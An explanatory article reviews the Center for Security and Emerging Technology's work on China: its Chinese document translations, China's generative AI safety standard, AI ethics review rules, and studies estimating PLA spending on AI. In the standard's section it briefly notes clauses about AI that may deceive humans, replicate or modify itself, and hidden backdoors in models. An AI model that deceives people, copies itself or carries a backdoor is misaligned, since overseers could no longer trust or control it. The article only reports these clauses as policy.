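# CSET's research on China's AI: translations, military procurement studies, and policy and talent analysis

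## What is CSET, and what do its translations of Chinese documents offer?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington. Its researchers study how new technologies, especially AI, affect national and international security, and a good deal of their work is about China. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET in 2019 and became its interim executive director in 2025, calls it Washington's first think tank devoted entirely to security and emerging technology. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), she traces its approach to a staff that from the start combined data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise. Private donors, including some technology companies, fund its work.

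CSET relies on open-source research, meaning research that uses publicly available material such as laws, tenders, company websites and scientific papers. This work requires linguists to read Chinese tenders, people to collect several thousand of them, and people who know the technology to judge what the buyers wanted. China's public record is large partly because provincial officials and company managers need to read the state's plans to carry them out. The record excludes secret programs, and the authorities decide what goes into it.

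Three terms recur in this research. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's term for modernization through AI and related technologies, following mechanization and informatization. Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's strategy of joining its civilian and defense sectors so that the military can draw on civilian technology.

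The most important purchasing documents are requests for proposal (RFPs) and award notices. An RFP is a published notice of what a buyer wants, inviting suppliers to bid, so it isn't evidence that the buyer has the product. An award notice names the supplier that won a contract, but it doesn't prove that the product arrived or works. Toner writes that CSET uses the PLA's contracting records "to assess what China is going to do before they do it". RFPs do give an early look at what the PLA wants, but armies want many things they never get, so her claim is somewhat stronger than the documents alone can support.

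### Ben Murphy and the catalog

Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, runs the team that translates Chinese documents into English for policymakers who do not read Chinese. Before joining CSET, he spent 14 years at the CIA as a linguist, analyst, editor, instructor, translation manager and project manager, according to his CSET staff profile, *Ben Murphy*. He holds a master's degree in East Asian studies from Harvard and studied in Taipei and in Fujian province in mainland China.

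Each CSET translation follows a fixed layout. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a typical example, opens with a short English summary, followed by the Chinese title, the issuing body, the date, a link to the source and a link to an archived copy, which still works if the original disappears. The header also names the translator and editor. CSET describes its translation team as in-house, but an outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, translated this document and Murphy edited it.

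Some of the translator's footnotes change how an English reader would understand a rule. This document instructs AI companies to balance "foreign" and domestic training data. The translator explains in a footnote that the Chinese word, 境外, literally means outside the borders of mainland China, so it also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Without the footnote, an English reader would probably take a Taiwanese website for a domestic source, since Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China.

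CSET has translated a wide range of documents, including Beijing city's AI industrial policy, the technology export restrictions that complicated a sale of TikTok, the 2019 budget of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and a 2018 Ministry of Education plan for training AI specialists. It has also translated one of the most detailed local plans for military-civil fusion, in which officials try to steer new technologies toward the PLA's needs. A few of the translated documents come from outside mainland China, such as a Taiwanese bill on technology leaks and Russia's 2019 AI strategy.

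File numbers give a rough idea of the catalog's size. The generative AI document of April 2024 is number 588, and a draft ethics regulation translated in May 2026 is number 672. If every number became a published translation, CSET has published close to 700 and adds three or four a month. This is only an estimate, because the numbers are not strictly in date order (number 661 is dated sixteen days later than 672).

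Readers can request a document through a form on CSET's website. The catalog has therefore grown by topic and by request, so the number of entries on a subject is a poor measure of how much Beijing cares about it. Compared with other translation projects, CSET's catalog is more of a reference collection of official texts. Stanford's DigiChina also gathers experts to comment on a single document, while Interpret: China, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, translates writing by Chinese officials and scholars and adds commentary. Jeffrey Ding's weekly newsletter, ChinAI, leans toward what Chinese writers say among themselves. Ding told a McKinsey podcast that a typical issue translates an article, a white paper or a blog post.

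### Five-year plans and "Chokepoints"

CSET publishes Translation Snapshots, short posts that group translations on one theme and summarize each. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) of August 21 covers the 14th Five-Year Plan, China's master plan for 2021–2025, and the sector plans that followed it. The master plan, published in March 2021, contains relatively few numerical targets but includes a section of objectives for 2035. CSET notes that this is the fullest version China has released, although Chinese officials call it an "outline".

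Much of the detail is in the later plans:

| Plan | Published in Chinese | In English from CSET | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | November 2021 | February 2022 | Wider access to data, with tighter data security |
| National standards | December 2021 | January 2022 | Alignment with international standards, to make Chinese companies more competitive abroad |
| Transport | January 2022 | May 2023 | AI, blockchain and cloud computing in traffic and freight, with goals for 2025, 2030 and 2035 |
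| Technology market | September 2022 | November 2022 | Turning research into products; new routes to foreign technology through transfer and recruitment |
| Education | January 2025 | August 2025 | Ideological teaching first, then basic research, ties between universities and companies, and AI in schools |
| Agriculture | April 2025 | April 2025 | Worry about food security; a more self-sufficient biotech industry |

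Someone who read only the parent plan would miss most of this. The recruitment of foreign talent, for example, is in a plan about technology markets, where an outsider might not think to look. The table also indicates the waiting time, which ranged from 23 days for agriculture to almost 16 months for transport. The catalog has minor errors. In the Snapshot, the education plan appears under the Chinese title of the agriculture plan.

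A translated plan is good evidence of where officials intend to put money and attention, but readers need other sources to find out what those officials achieved. One contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that solar power went far beyond what the 14th plan foresaw, and hopes that the new plan will prove just as wrong. Results can also fall short of a plan. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Berlin institute MERICS cautions against reading the new plan's large bet on AI as a forecast, seeing "a lot of hype" and no guarantee of success.

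"Chokepoints", which CSET published in May 2022, draws on a 2018 series in the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* about 35 technologies for which China depended on imports. CSET made the articles available in English for the first time. State newspapers rarely list their own country's weaknesses, which makes the series more credible than a boast would be.

Still, the writers may have had a reason to make the situation look bleak. Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies* explains that party leaders' phrase for technologies Chinese firms cannot make without foreign help is a call to action, meant to get officials, scientists and industrialists to build them. A newspaper article about such a dependency can serve the same purpose.

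The series describes 2018, so it is not a current inventory. The aim behind it has lasted. According to Caixin's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China’s Five-Year Plan* (2025), the leadership still wants greater technological self-reliance in 2026–2030 and has made AI central to industrial modernization.

Progress on the dependencies themselves is uneven. CSET's updated Supply Chain Explorer, an online tool about the chip industry, shows advances in China's chipmaking alongside areas where the United States keeps a sizable lead. Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, told CNBC in November 2025 that China's chip fabrication still lagged significantly, and gave US and allied export controls on manufacturing equipment as the cause. (Export controls are rules that require a license to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or to supply listed organizations.)

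### Safety or security?

Technical standards are more specific than plans, because they tell companies what to do. The generative AI document of February 2024 came from a national committee on cybersecurity standards. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among the many organizations that helped to draft it. It applies to services for the public in mainland China, and its demands are precise:

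- A company must reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
- It should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it weekly.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 forbidden questions.
- It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of 300 permitted ones, and these have to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

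Because of the limit on refusals, a chatbot that changed the subject whenever Chinese politics came up would fail the test. The drafters evidently want chatbots to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

The document's title contains the word 安全 (anquan), which can be translated as either "safety" or "security". Safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from people who intend harm. The Chinese drafters gave the document the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but CSET's title uses "Safety" instead. CSET explains in a footnote that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, and say less about deliberate abuse or sabotage.

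The two titles give an English reader different impressions. A reader who sees "AI safety" on a Chinese standard may think of models that deceive their users or escape control, and infer that Beijing shares the worries of Western researchers. "Security" suggests hackers, or the security of the state. The text supports both readings. Companies must be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and must watch for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. But the appendix of 31 risks starts with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, followed by harm to the image of the state. Copyright, privacy and inaccurate answers are much further down.

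CSET's choice is defensible, since the company that runs a chatbot would treat its insulting the Party as a malfunction rather than sabotage. The footnote's explanation fits less well with the top of the risk list, because inciting separatism is generally deliberate. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more critical, arguing that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety and security are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Readers who agree will find CSET's title too favorable. Someone hoping for cooperation between the two countries could point to the clause on self-replicating AI and find the official title needlessly cold.

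CSET also translates anquan differently from one document to the next. In November 2025 it translated a draft standard on training data as *Cybersecurity Technology*, with a note explaining that the translator chooses "safety", "security" or a combination of the two. The English title uses "Safety Specifications". By May 2026, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the final version of the national standard on generative AI services, the same training-data standard appears as "Security Specifications". The same sentence mentions a companion standard on data labeling and keeps "Safety" in its title, although the Chinese word is the same. Someone searching by English title could easily mistake the one training-data standard for two.

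The footnotes can prevent such mistakes only if they stay with the text. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reuses CSET's translations, and its copy of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* carries a notice that the translators' notes may be missing.

The standard changed considerably after the committee's document of February 2024, which led to a draft national standard that May. The government issued the final standard in April 2025, put it online at the end of June and brought it into force on November 1, 2025. CSET published an English version in May 2026. The main chapters of the final standard no longer include the clause about deceptive and self-replicating AI, so the 2024 translation is out of date on that point. They also omit the requirement to assess the supply chain for chips, which CSET had highlighted in 2024. New rules cover AI that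 runs on a user's own device and hidden backdoors in models. The figures for keywords and refusals have moved to an appendix of reference methods, although a 90 percent pass rate for generated content remains in the main text.

China finalized its standards on training data and data labeling in April 2025. Eight months later, CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) of December 19 reported that CSET had not seen a public full text of either one, and called the delays a step backward in transparency. CSET's translations of the two standards are therefore based on drafts from April 2024. They show what the drafters had in mind a year before the standards were finalized, and are best cited as drafts.

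CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese firms compete so hard and release models so quickly. One way to find out whether companies comply is to check later. Ding did this kind of follow-up in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, where he looked at three Chinese AI safety benchmarks after their announcement. He acknowledges that he may have missed some activity and that developers can run such tests on their own, but he took the exercise as a reminder to check again "months and years after the initial hullabaloo".

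### The AI ethics review measures

In August 2025, eleven Chinese bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft regulation on ethics reviews. CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), sets out how a review would work. A company, university or hospital whose AI project may raise ethical risks submits it to its own ethics committee or to one at an outside service center. The application describes the algorithm, data sources, expected users and plan for controlling risks. At least five members attend the meeting, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or send it back for revision. In most cases, follow-up reviews take place at least once a year.

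Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, and then a follow-up about every six months:

- systems that fuse human and machine and strongly affect a person's behavior, mental state or health;
- algorithms that can mobilize public opinion or steer "social consciousness";
- highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake.

A project can be exempt from the expert review if it already goes through another approval regime, such as the one for generative AI, and that regime includes ethics requirements.

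CSET writes in its summary that the committees must confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The drafters wrote only "public order". In China the two mean nearly the same thing, and the category about public opinion supports that reading. Still, the Party-led wording is CSET's interpretation, and readers see it before the text.

The draft was already out of date when this translation appeared on May 12, 2026. The ministry and nine other departments had adopted the final measures on March 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments* (2026), and had changed "Ethics Management Services" in the title to "Ethics Review and Services". CSET acknowledged the final version in its summary and promised a translation. It had also translated an earlier draft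 on science ethics in general, and the page for that translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, now directs readers to the final text. But a company lawyer who needed the rule in force that spring was better off with Geopolitechs' newsletter *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which had an unofficial English version of the final measures.

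### What a human translator adds

Another reader, a blogger, ran the final measures through Google's translator in early April and posted the result as B2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), calling it "very clumsy and difficult to follow in places" and asking for something more accurate. The errors begin in the translated title, which lists the industry ministry and "other ten departments", making eleven when there were ten in total. Even so, the blogger had a usable idea of the regulation within a week, more than a month before CSET released its translation of even the draft.

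Criticisms of machine translation quickly go out of date. One example is an essay Ding featured in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, in which a translator found ChatGPT's output no better than Google's and often very rough. Recent defenses of human translators rest on judgment and responsibility. CIA's *Thoughtful Translation Is Our Foundation* (2026), a recruiting brochure, concedes that anyone with internet access can get a basic translation, but says nuance, dialect and cultural meaning require people. Ren Wen, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said in a story carried by Our Today that AI can replace low- and middle-level work but is unlikely to displace the best translators soon. The same story adds that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a mistranslated contract. Recruiters and deans of translation schools have an interest in defending human translators,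 but the point about responsibility seems sound. It applies to CSET, whose translations name a translator and an editor whom readers can write to.

Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* is better evidence of what a person contributes. One entry, 21世纪海上力量——海军设想, is the Chinese name of Sea Power 21, a US Navy plan. A literal translation in a report on the PLA would make it look like a Chinese vision of naval power in the 21st century. For a missile that the Chinese call "Gecko", after NATO's name for it, Murphy gives the Russian name, Osa, which means wasp. He marks guesses as tentative, and some notes are very brief (one reads only "CAS thing", for the Chinese Academy of Sciences). He was still revising entries in March 2026, and the American Translators Association's Chinese division lists the glossary among its resources. A good language model might get many of these terms right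 today, but the model, or a person checking its work, can still compare its translations with the glossary.

CSET also uses machine translation when there is too much text for people to translate. Its Scout tool helps users skim Chinese articles, and the *Documentation* from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) states that people review the models' output but that errors may remain. CSET's military researchers relied on machine translation for some 9,000 PLA procurement requests. This division of labor is reasonable because one bad sentence among thousands of requests will rarely change a finding, whereas a mistranslated word in the title of a standard can mislead everyone who cites it.

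## How did "Harnessed Lightning" measure the Chinese military's use of AI?

Before 2021, most writing about AI in the PLA focused on what Chinese officers hoped to have one day. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, looked at what the PLA was buying. It used notices that the PLA and China's state-owned defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Its results describe that year and come from far fewer AI contracts than CSET has now. CSET's later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, uses 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024.

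### From 66,207 records to 343 contracts

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All procurement records collected | 66,207 |
| Equipment awards, including software | 21,086 |
| Awards with public details | 18,354 |
| Awards matching at least one of 14 keywords | 523 |
| Awards kept after manual review | 343 |

The first cut removed RFPs, inquiries and other notices that show only demand. The second removed awards marked confidential or secret, for which the researchers had little beyond a title. (One of the report's tables adds up to 18,573 public awards instead of 18,354, but the difference is too small to matter.)

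The keywords included "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "unmanned", "automatic", "robot", "prediction" and "learning". Several of these produced irrelevant matches, such as military education for "learning" and factory machinery for "automatic". The researchers read the 523 matches and discarded 180.

The remaining contracts were still a broad collection, as Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge. They counted off-the-shelf drones because Chinese notices rarely distinguish remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones. They also counted automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, but not "intelligent" welding. The cheapest contract was for a $1,300 sound-and-light alarm. Another, which they classified under autonomous vehicles, was partly for algorithms that use the principles of seismic imaging to estimate how deep a projectile has penetrated.

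"Harnessed Lightning" lists a satellite launch center's contract for the "autonomous and controllable transformation" of some software among its examples of electronic warfare, but its inclusion looks like a language problem. The English phrase is probably a literal translation of 自主可控, a stock phrase for technology that China controls without depending on foreigners. If so, the center was replacing foreign software, and the contract had nothing to do with AI.

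The researchers sorted the 343 contracts by hand into seven uses, plus "other". They then checked their labels with Elicit, an AI research assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. For each contract, they gave Elicit some of their labels for other contracts as examples and had it predict the label. Its predictions matched theirs half the time. One author reviewed the mismatches, changed some labels and ran Elicit again, which raised the match rate to 62 percent. Where the labels still differed, the researchers kept the human one.

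This isn't strong confirmation, since the author had seen Elicit's answers before changing the labels. Having two people label the contracts separately would have been a better test. But GPT-3 was a weak model by today's standards, so its disagreement is weak evidence too.

Elicit also searched 1,000 rows of the original data for contracts that the keywords had missed. It flagged a few, but none involved AI. This is mildly reassuring, but even if the rows were a random sample, the keywords could still have missed about 50 contracts among the public awards.

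CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains the 343 notices with machine translations, so readers can check whether each one should have been included. It doesn't contain the rejected contracts or the other 18,000 awards, which readers would need to recalculate AI's share of the total.

### What the contracts were for

| Use | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | "Drone swarm targets" for the Ground Force |
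| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | A system for processing text in several languages |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | "Intelligent" packaging for bullets |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | Software that groups online opinion by theme |
| Simulation and training | 22 | A flight simulator for drone pilots |
| Command and control | 15 | A decision model for battalion and company commanders |
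| Automated target recognition | 14 | Deep learning to detect targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | An accelerator card for a Chinese-made processor |

The drone swarm contract, worth about $900,000, shows how little a notice may reveal. Fedasiuk and colleagues discuss it as evidence of interest in swarm combat, but say they cannot tell what an engagement would look like. The word "targets" suggests that the Ground Force may instead have wanted drones for its gunners to practice on.

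The decision model came from 4Paradigm, one of China's largest business AI companies, and the contract included software for teaming humans with machines. Most of the command contracts were less informative, with names such as "smart management systems". Those with enough detail seemed meant to help commanders decide rather than replace them. "Harnessed Lightning" assumes that the important command projects are secret, so it also uses advertisements from companies that claim the PLA as a client, which are weaker evidence than contracts.

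Contract counts can also mislead in comparisons between the services. "Harnessed Lightning" says the Air Force "appears much less interested in AI procurement" than the Ground Force or Navy because it awarded only ten AI contracts. But that count is low mainly because the Air Force published just 199 equipment awards of any kind. AI's share of them was 5 percent, exactly the average for the five service branches.

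### Who sold it

The notices named 273 suppliers. Most won a single contract, and none won more than four. The researchers looked up each supplier's website, job advertisements and ownership records, and classed 166 suppliers, or 61 percent, as private companies. Subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises made up about 25 percent and universities 9 percent. Most of the private companies had fewer than 50 employees.

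"Harnessed Lightning" overstates this result in two places. The main text states that private companies won 61 percent of the contracts, but that figure is their share of suppliers. The executive summary describes most suppliers as private technology companies founded after 2010, but by the report's own count, 108 of the 273 suppliers (40 percent) were private companies founded since 2010. Many small, young companies did sell AI-related goods to the PLA and the state defense companies, but it doesn't follow that they received most of the money.

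Only 22 suppliers, or 8 percent, appeared on any of three US lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports, a Treasury list restricts investment, and a Defense Department list identifies companies with military ties. US officials presume that they will deny licenses for sensitive goods going to known Chinese military users, even if they are unlisted, but the user can be hard to identify. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, an unlisted distributor of American and Japanese measuring instruments, won a contract to supply "intelligent" sensors to China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned company on the Defense Department list. An American manufacturer selling to the distributor might never learn who the final customer was. The 8 percent figure therefore reflects a real gap in the lists, but adding hundreds of tiny companies would be laborious, and new ones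 could take their place.

### The $1.6 billion estimate

The spending estimate takes three steps:

- 343 AI contracts ÷ 18,354 public awards = about 1.9 percent.
- 41 percent of China's official 2021 defense budget of $209 billion = about $86 billion for equipment. (The 41 percent dates from 2017, the last year with a published breakdown.)
- 1.9 percent of $86 billion = about $1.6 billion a year.

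The contracts themselves add up to far less than $1.6 billion. Of the 343, 205 stated a value, averaging $240,000 and totaling $49 million. (An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too high.) If the other 138 cost the same on average, the total would be about $82 million for eight months, or $123 million for a year. The researchers therefore inferred more than nine-tenths of the $1.6 billion rather than observing it.

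The estimate treats AI's share of contracts as its share of spending, which works only if the average AI contract costs the same as the average contract overall. If AI contracts cost a tenth as much as the average, the estimate falls from $1.6 billion to $160 million. If they cost twice as much, it rises to $3.2 billion. "Harnessed Lightning" gives no average price for the other contracts, which range from toilet seats to combat drones. The $86 billion also covers warships and fighter aircraft.

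CSET calls $1.6 billion a "floor" because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much AI money goes to research. But the PLA also has costly secret projects that have little to do with AI, and including those could lower AI's share. Treating the estimate as a minimum requires assuming that AI contracts are no cheaper than other purchases, that AI's share of the hidden spending is at least as large as its share of the visible spending, and that the broad definition hasn't inflated the count.

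The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. State-owned companies, research institutes and other bodies outside the five service branches awarded four-fifths of the public contracts. Only about 1 percent of their contracts involved AI, although one of them, CASC, was the largest single buyer of AI, with 82 contracts. For the service branches, the share was 5 percent. Since the equipment budget belongs to the military, one could argue for using the service branches' share, which would give an estimate of $4.3 billion.

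Fedasiuk and colleagues are more careful in the body of the report, where they write that if public contracts reflect the PLA's priorities, it likely spends more than $1.6 billion. In a later news item, CSET dropped both the condition and the "likely", stating that the PLA "spends at least $1.6 billion each year". Spending in the low billions is plausible, but these contracts cannot establish a minimum.

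### Did China spend as much as the United States?

"Harnessed Lightning" concludes that Chinese military spending on AI was probably similar to American spending. It uses a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for China. For the United States in 2020, it cites $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems.

The $2.7 billion figure comes from *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019). To set an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold assumed that the part of China's 2018 science budget the finance ministry had left unexplained was all military. They counted 60 percent of it as research and development, then assumed that 1 to 10 percent of the research was on AI, as in civilian programs. This gave a range of $300 million to $2.7 billion, with "very low certainty", and they asked readers not to cite such component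 figures in isolation.

Even the civilian percentages are in dispute. For one large group of programs, Acharya and Arnold put AI's share at 3 to 13 percent, while the Science & Technology Policy Institute put it at 0.7 percent. The $2.7 billion and $1.6 billion figures also can't be the top and bottom of the same estimate, because the first is for research in 2018 and the second is for equipment in 2020.

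The Chinese range is best compared with American spending on AI and autonomy together, because drones and other vehicles are the largest group in the Chinese count. The American range is then $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which barely overlaps with the Chinese one. Lower prices in China narrow the difference. An endnote puts the yuan's purchasing power at four times the dollar's, apparently misreading a statistic which means that about four yuan buy in China what a dollar buys in America. At the exchange rate of the time, close to seven yuan to the dollar, the same money would buy roughly two-thirds more in China. Adjusting for this would raise the Chinese range to about $2.6 billion to $4.5 billion, close to the American range, although "Harnessed Lightning" rightly warns that such adjustments work poorly for military goods.

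A broader count of American spending suggests that the United States spends more than China. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), which Fedasiuk co-wrote, searched the Pentagon's research budget for words such as "algorithm", "automatic", "robot" and "unmanned". It found about $15.5 billion for autonomy over three years, or more than $5 billion a year, excluding purchases of finished equipment. It also found $5.9 billion for AI, most of it overlapping with autonomy. One keyword could cause a whole line of research to be counted, and Konaev and colleagues advise treating the sums as a sign of priorities more than as financial estimates. Still, this search resembles the one that produced the Chinese figure, and it puts American research alone at about twice the top of the unadjusted Chinese range.

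Parity is therefore possible but unproven. MIT Technology Review had used CSET's 2019 figures to report that the United States could be outspending China on defense AI. The 2021 estimate helped counter a much higher, unsubstantiated figure. The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* contrasted it with the $70 billion that an American general had projected for China's total AI spending in 2020. The US-China comparison is now out of date. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* describes dramatic growth in US government investment by 2024, concentrated in the Defense Department.

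### Submarines, jamming and autonomous weapons

"Harnessed Lightning" infers what the PLA plans to do with AI from the contracts, along with Chinese research papers, military writing and advertisements. It expects the PLA to use AI to challenge the US advantage in undersea warfare. Only five of the 343 contracts were for autonomous underwater vehicles, though a few others concerned seabed mapping or recognizing targets at sea. Most of the vehicle contracts were for aircraft.

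Some of the undersea examples have weak evidence behind them. The Navy gave an ocean-mapping contract to a company that also sells a sonar device. The company's video shows a fishing boat towing the device. "Harnessed Lightning" suggests that the device could help to find American submarines in a crisis, but doesn't show that the Navy bought it.

The better evidence comes from outside the contracts. China began building a network of underwater sensors in 2017, and in 2020 one Chinese autonomous vehicle dived below 10,000 meters while another spent 37 days at sea. These show growing technical ability, but they don't show that China can use such vehicles to hunt submarines. "Harnessed Lightning" acknowledges that limited batteries and unreliable computer vision may keep them from changing the military balance.

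"Harnessed Lightning" also predicts that the PLA will use AI to jam and blind American sensors and communications. A Chinese textbook on electronic warfare supports this directly. It describes US forces as extremely dependent on their networks and explains how breaking the communications could paralyze the rest. The 29 contracts for information and electronic warfare are weaker evidence, because they include a $160,000 "microwave reconnaissance jamming drone" but also monitoring of online opinion, defenses against hackers and filters that protect the PLA's own signals from interference. Of seven electronic warfare contracts the paper lists as examples, only the one for the drone is plainly for jamming.

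"Harnessed Lightning" counts 29 AI contracts for information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. They make up 8 percent of the AI total and rank fourth, far behind the 121 for vehicles. The paper nevertheless concludes that "a plurality" of the PLA's equipment contracts concern these areas. Even adding all 63 intelligence and surveillance contracts would bring the number only to 92.

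Fedasiuk made a similar leap when he wrote on Twitter, in a post quoted by the South China Morning Post, that the PLA was buying AI to "wargame Taiwan operations", among other tasks. The report mentions purchases of war-gaming software, but it doesn't connect any of them to Taiwan. Its picture of a Taiwan war game comes from a Chinese institute that used an $80 computer game available on Steam.

"Harnessed Lightning" is more cautious about lethal autonomous weapons. Fourteen contracts concerned target recognition, and researchers at military laboratories wrote openly about using deep learning to make missiles more accurate. A weapon that chooses its own targets needs target-recognition software, but a human-controlled weapon can use it too, and older forms date from the 1970s. In 2021 three PLA researchers warned that fully autonomous weapons lacked moral responsibility and challenged international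 humanitarian law, while other officers argued that humans would be too slow to respond to an attack without them. The paper concludes that the PLA "may yet develop" weapons that find and attack people on their own. That warning is reasonable, but the paper goes too far when it names two laboratories as apparently "driving" the development of such weapons in China, because it only documents their research on recognizing and tracking targets.

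## What do the newer military studies show, now that Beijing has restricted its data?

In the spring of 2023, foreign researchers lost access to several Chinese databases. The best known was China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), an academic platform with 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China. CNKI warned universities in March and cut off parts of its collection in April. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, users lost access to theses and dissertations, conference proceedings, the national census and statistical yearbooks. Qichacha, a database of Chinese companies, began asking for a Chinese phone number. Its rival Tianyancha became inaccessible without a mainland internet address. Overseas customers also lost access to Wind, a major source of financial data.

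The closures are well documented, but Beijing's motive is less certain. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that studies by American think tanks had alarmed senior officials and were at least part of the reason. Bloomberg's account of the story mentions two CSET reports, one on the PLA's access to American-designed AI chips ("Silicon Twist", June 2022) and one on how Beijing recruits talent abroad. Other possible causes include new rules on data exports, which China's internet regulator had been enforcing since September 2022, and the authorities' investigations of foreign consultancies in spring 2023. CSET told reporters it had no insight into what triggered the restrictions.

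In a public statement, CSET called the loss of CNKI material "dismaying" but said it would carry on. In an essay for Time, it argued that without good data, analysts are more likely to assume the worst about China, and people with strong opinions and little evidence gain influence. CSET has an interest in keeping the records open, but the argument is plausible.

The essay listed contracts among the records that had disappeared. But CSET has since analyzed about 12,000 AI-related procurement notices from 2023 and 2024, so the PLA clearly kept publishing them.

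### Who won the contracts?

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which CSET published in September 2025, covers 2,857 award notices. Its authors, Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, used a language model for work that the 2021 team had done mostly by hand:

1. They searched procurement records for several hundred Chinese keywords to find notices that might involve AI.
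2. They sorted the results with a second set of keywords, this time looking only at project titles.
3. They gave each notice to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a definition of "AI-related" and asked it to decide.
4. They accepted the result if the keywords and the model agreed. If not, a person read the notice and decided.

The model then extracted the winner, the other bidders and the prices. This is a sensible way to handle thousands of documents, but agreement between the title keywords and the model is limited evidence that a purchase involves AI. The keywords include "data", "analysis", "server" and "experiment", which could match many unrelated purchases. If the model also wrongly counted one of these as AI, nobody would read the notice. The definition of AI is also broad, and includes data processing and hardware that "may incorporate" AI. CSET staff checked a subset and describe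 the model's work as accurate, but they give no error rate.

The notices name 1,560 winners. CSET credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations and then looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two:

| Type of winner | Organizations | Contracts | Total of stated values | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
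| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The first two figures for state-owned enterprises follow from CSET's other numbers.)

Nontraditional vendors, companies that do not report state ownership, make up nearly three-quarters of the 338 vendors and won more contracts than either of the other groups. But state-owned enterprises received about 63 percent of the money recorded in the table, and more than half of that went to their research institutes. Eleven of the fifteen vendors with the most contracts are state-owned enterprises or defense-linked research institutions. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military electronics, won 90 contracts, while the top nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

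The 764 contracts are nearly half of those won by the 338 winners that CSET classified, but only 27 percent of all 2,857 contracts. CSET did not classify the other 1,222 winners, which had one contract each. Many of them are probably small companies, which would raise the nontraditional share, but the report doesn't have the data to confirm this.

CSET thinks that many of these "nontraditional" vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, counts as nontraditional because it does not call itself state-owned, although its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested in it. The company sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. CSET calls this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector selling the PLA a complete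 military system.

Universities with no obvious military role also won contracts. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated 29 as high or very high risk for their defense ties and 14 as medium or low, and had not rated the other eight. Beijing University of Technology, one of the unrated universities, won a contract for a prototype to help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together. A foreign university using the Australian list to vet its partners would have found no risk rating for it.

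CSET's evidence on competition is weaker. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, almost the same as state-owned enterprises at 63 percent. But each notice lists at most three bidders, so the calculation leaves out companies that placed fourth or lower. CSET acknowledges this gap but still suggests that the similar rates are evidence against the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition.

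### Is the PLA buying more AI?

CSET counted 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is an increase of about 20 percent, although the report gives 16 percent and describes the eight-month period as seven months. The stated value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

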